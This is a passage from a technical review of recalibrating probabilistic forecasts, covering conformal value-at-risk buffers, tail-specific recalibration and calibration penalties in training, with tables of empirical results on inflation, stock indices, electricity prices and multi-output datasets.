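For quarterly US inflation from 1961 to 2014, the combined forecast clearly failed three of four tests of uniformity. Every recalibrated version passed all four, but the scores improved less consistently. In the table, positive numbers are improvements. The interval score rewards narrow intervals and penalises outcomes outside them, and the upper-tail score is a censored likelihood score.

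| Map | Log score | 95% interval score | Upper-tail score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed beta | +0.032 | +0.058 | −0.018 |
| Updated beta | +0.026 | +0.125 | −0.004 |
| Fixed spline | −0.045 | +0.081 | −0.023 |
| Updated spline | +0.013 | +0.036 | −0.001 |

Only the interval-score gains of the two updated maps are statistically significant. None of the four improved the upper tail, although the original forecast gave high inflation too much probability. The fixed spline probably had too many parameters for the data. By a standard approximation, estimating k parameters from N observations worsens the log score by k/(2N) on average. With 13 parameters and 150 quarters, the most that were available, the loss is 0.043. With 1,258 trading days it would be 0.005, so splines are less risky for daily returns.

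### Conformal limits on losses

Conformal methods correct a forecast using its past errors, without assuming a shape for the distribution. For value at risk, they usually correct the forecast at a single probability level. *Proxy-Reliance Control in Conformal Recalibration of One-Sided Value-at-Risk* (2026) cites recent applications to portfolios and to large panels of crypto-assets.

Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès proposed in 2021, works by feedback. To keep exceedances at a target rate α, it changes the level αₜ that it uses on day t according to

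αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − eₜ),

where eₜ is 1 after an exceedance and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the speed. A lower αₜ means a wider limit. With a target of 1%, it takes 99 days without an exceedance to undo the effect of one.

Adding up the updates over T days shows that the average exceedance rate differs from α by |αₜ − α₁|/(γT), where αₜ is the final level. The level stays roughly between 0 and 1, because at 0 the limit becomes infinite and exceedances stop. The difference therefore approaches zero as T grows, however the market behaves. But with γ = 0.005 and 1,751 days, this guarantee only keeps the difference within 11 percentage points, so good results over a few years depend more on the data than on the guarantee.

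Schmitt (2026), in *Taming Tail Risk in Financial Markets*, compares feedback methods to a buffer based on the size of past errors. Each day's error is the loss minus the forecast value at risk. Schmitt takes a high quantile of these errors, with more weight on recent days, and adds it to the next forecast. A second version also gives more weight to days when recent volatility was similar to today's. Both versions use a slightly higher quantile than the target implies, to allow for the limited number of past errors. With 250 equally weighted days and a 1% target, for instance, the buffer is the 99.4% quantile rather than the 99% quantile.

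Schmitt tested them on a broad US stock index from January 2018 to December 2024 (1,751 days), starting from three forecasts of the 1% value at risk. Each cell shows the share of days when the loss exceeded the limit, followed by the average limit as a percentage loss.

| Base forecast | Uncorrected | Adaptive conformal inference | Time-weighted buffer | Buffer also weighted by volatility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
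| Historical simulation | 1.83%; 3.41 | 1.48%; 4.57 | 0.86%; 4.93 | 0.63%; 5.21 |
| GARCH, Student's t | 1.94%; 2.60 | 1.14%; 3.30 | 0.86%; 3.25 | 0.63%; 3.81 |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 4.05%; 1.98 | 1.14%; 3.79 | 0.91%; 3.75 | 0.80%; 3.13 |

The time-weighted buffer brings the exceedance rates of all three forecasts close to 1%, but it raises the average limit by 45%, 25% and 89%. Some increase is unavoidable because the original limits were too low. The choice of base forecast still matters, since historical simulation and GARCH have the same exceedance rate with this buffer, but the GARCH limit is a third lower.

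The version that also weights by volatility may be too cautious. For GARCH, the 95% confidence interval for its exceedance rate is 0.17% to 0.80%, entirely below the target. It has an advantage when the base forecast adapts slowly. With historical simulation, losses exceeded its limit on 0.86% of days in the most volatile fifth of the test, compared with 1.14% for the time-weighted buffer and 2.29% for adaptive conformal inference, which widens the limit only after losses exceed it.

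Schmitt then applied the methods, without retuning them, to ten industry portfolios and six portfolios sorted by company size and book-to-market ratio. The table gives averages over the 16 portfolios for the time-weighted buffer.

| Base forecast | Distance from 1%, before | Distance from 1%, after | Average limit, before | Average limit, after | Portfolios passing the dynamic quantile test, after |
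|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historical simulation | 0.68 points | 0.22 points | 3.89 | 5.54 | 0 of 16 |
| GARCH, Student's t | 0.72 points | 0.16 points | 3.23 | 3.88 | 13 of 16 |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 3.32 points | 0.14 points | 2.44 | 4.47 | 6 of 16 |

The improvement carries over, although the 16 portfolios are far from independent replications because they share the same market and the same seven years. The last column shows that exceedances under historical simulation still cluster after the correction, because the method reacts too slowly and a buffer cannot fix that. A buffer at one level also does not indicate how large the losses beyond the limit will be.

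### Recalibrating only the tail

Allen and colleagues wrote in 2025 that methods for recalibrating the tail "currently do not exist", largely because forecasters had no tools to evaluate the results. Their definition of tail calibration provided such tools. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* then added a penalty for tail miscalibration to the training loss, which encourages tail calibration but does not guarantee it.

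*Towards Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasts for Events of Interest via Outcome-Conditional Recalibration* (Wessel and Allen, October 2026) proposes a way to correct finished forecasts. The method divides the possible outcomes into intervals, such as losses above 5% and everything else. For each interval, it uses the outcomes that fell there to learn a separate recalibration map. It then rescales the intervals' probabilities so that each interval's average probability matches how often outcomes fell in it.

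Suppose the stock in the Student's t example has a volatility of 2%. The normal forecast gives a loss above 5% a probability of 0.62%, but such losses occur on 1.2% of days. If a loss exceeds 5%, the forecast gives it a 0.5% chance of exceeding 8%, but the true chance is 20%. With enough data, rescaling corrects the 0.62% to 1.2%, and the map within the interval corrects the 0.5% to 20%. Together, they raise the forecast probability of a loss above 8% from 0.003% to 0.24%.

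But 1,000 days contain only about 12 losses above 5%, including two or three above 8%. These 12 are all the data available for fitting the shape of the tail, and beyond the largest loss the map is based on no more information than an ordinary isotonic map.

The rescaling is also crude when the forecast changes daily. With two intervals, it multiplies the odds of a large loss by the same constant every day, so it cannot correct both errors in a model that overstates that risk in calm markets and understates it in turbulent ones.

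Wessel and Allen tested the method on forecasts of hourly German electricity prices for 2019 and 2020, with negative prices as the event of interest. Every week they refitted the corrections to the previous 182 days. They calculated the calibration error for negative prices at ten levels, using only the hours in which the price was negative.

| Correction | Error, negative prices | Error, all prices | CRPS |
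|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.061 | 0.0009 | 2.65 |
| Isotonic map for all prices | 0.064 | 0.0008 | 2.67 |
| Separate map for each interval | 0.005 | 0.0004 | 2.70 |

The ordinary map did not help with negative prices, while the separate maps reduced the error by more than 90% but made the CRPS 2% worse. The gain came from improving the predicted size of negative prices. The correction hardly improved their predicted frequency, which was already about right.

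The 2025 statement is therefore out of date, but the new method only partly fills the gap for stocks. It guarantees calibration within each interval only on the data used to fit the correction, and Wessel and Allen did not test it on stock returns. Negative prices occurred in 1.9% of hours from 2015 to 2020. At that rate, 182 days would contain about 80 such hours, several times the number of large losses one stock provides in four years. For a single portfolio, fitting a Pareto tail to the largest losses, as McNeil and Frey did for GARCH residuals, uses the few examples more efficiently because the assumed shape extends beyond the worst observed loss. Wessel and Allen's method would be better suited to data pooled from many stocks.

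### Correcting the stocks or the portfolio

With a joint forecast, one can correct the distribution for each stock or for a portfolio. Correcting each stock leaves the dependence between stocks unchanged, because the correction replaces each simulated return but keeps the order of that stock's returns across scenarios. A model that omits joint crashes therefore still omits them after the correction.

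Such a correction can make the portfolio forecast worse. In the earlier example, the forecast correlation is 0.3 instead of 0.2 and the forecast volatilities are 18% too low, and these two errors offset each other in the portfolio. Recalibrating each stock removes only the volatility error. The per-stock error falls from about 0.12 to zero, ignoring sampling noise, while the portfolio error rises from zero to 0.12.

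Correcting a portfolio's forecast directly fixes only that forecast and makes it inconsistent with the joint model of the stocks. Suppose the model has the right volatilities but too high a correlation. The correction lowers the portfolio's 1% value at risk from 2.6% to 2.1%, but the model's scenarios for the stocks still imply 2.6%. A manager who used those scenarios to work out the effect of selling one stock would start from the wrong total. Correcting several portfolios separately can also produce impossible combinations. If two halves of a portfolio each have a corrected volatility of 1%, the equal-weighted whole cannot have a volatility above 1%, but a separate correction could give it 1.05%.

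One way to restore agreement is to weight each joint scenario by the slope of the portfolio's map at that scenario's portfolio PIT value. This reproduces the corrected portfolio distribution but also changes the stock forecasts. In the example, the implied correlation falls from 0.30 to 0.22, and the stocks' volatilities, which were right before, become 5% too low. Correcting the stocks again and repeating both steps would bring the volatilities and the correlation close to their true values. Forecasts for other portfolios, particularly long-short ones, could still be wrong.

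Wu and Griffin suggest correcting each variable's distribution first, then correcting the dependence between variables separately, for example with a copula. This keeps the single-stock corrections intact, but estimating the dependence among 500 stocks is a much larger task than fitting 500 single-stock corrections.

### Penalties at several levels during training

Another approach is to train the model so that several of these forecasts are calibrated together. *Enforcing Calibration in Multi-Output Probabilistic Regression with Pre-rank Regularization* (2025), by Desobry, Zhalieva and Ben Taieb, adds a penalty to the training loss:

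average score + λ × calibration penalty.

The penalty is the average absolute calibration gap over a grid of levels, smoothed so that training can reduce it step by step. It can target any pre-rank function, such as a single output or the average of all outputs, or several at once. All the forecasts come from the same joint distribution, so they must be consistent with one another.

The table shows the remaining gaps on a dataset with 16 outputs. Each row is a model with a different penalty, and each column is a function used for testing.

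| Penalty on | Single outputs | Average of outputs | Dispersion | Dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.054 | 0.058 | 0.108 | 0.084 |
| Single outputs | 0.025 | 0.028 | 0.074 | 0.063 |
| Average | 0.030 | 0.024 | 0.087 | 0.072 |
| Dependence | 0.059 | 0.071 | 0.078 | 0.020 |
| Single outputs and average | 0.024 | 0.022 | 0.074 | 0.050 |
| Single outputs and dependence | 0.025 | 0.030 | 0.071 | 0.021 |

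A penalty on single outputs and their average more than halved both gaps and avoided the conflict that separate corrections can create. Dispersion improved less because the penalty does not target it. Penalising only the dependence made the forecasts for single outputs and their average slightly worse.

Across 18 datasets, the penalties generally reduced the gaps they targeted, although a penalty based on the forecast density had little effect on four of the datasets. Desobry and colleagues report no significant loss of accuracy. Their tuning rule chose the λ with the smallest gap among those whose energy score was at most 10% worse than the best unpenalised score, so some loss was possible. In a follow-up, Laajil and colleagues also found no systematic loss of accuracy. On the six datasets they highlight, the gaps fell from 0.061–0.114 to 0.020–0.050.

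A calibration penalty during training does not replace recalibration afterwards. *Probabilistic Calibration by Design for Neural Network Regression* notes that recalibrating a finished model has usually given better calibration than penalties, at least for single outputs. The 18 datasets used to test the penalties also have only two to 16 outputs each, far fewer than a forecast for 500 stocks would have.

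The penalty also does little to improve calibration in the tails. With 100 levels, errors confined to the regions below the 5% level and above the 95% level can add at most 0.002 to the average absolute gap, a tenth of the 0.02 that often remained after training. A version designed for forecasting large losses would have to weight the outer levels more heavily or penalise tail miscalibration directly.
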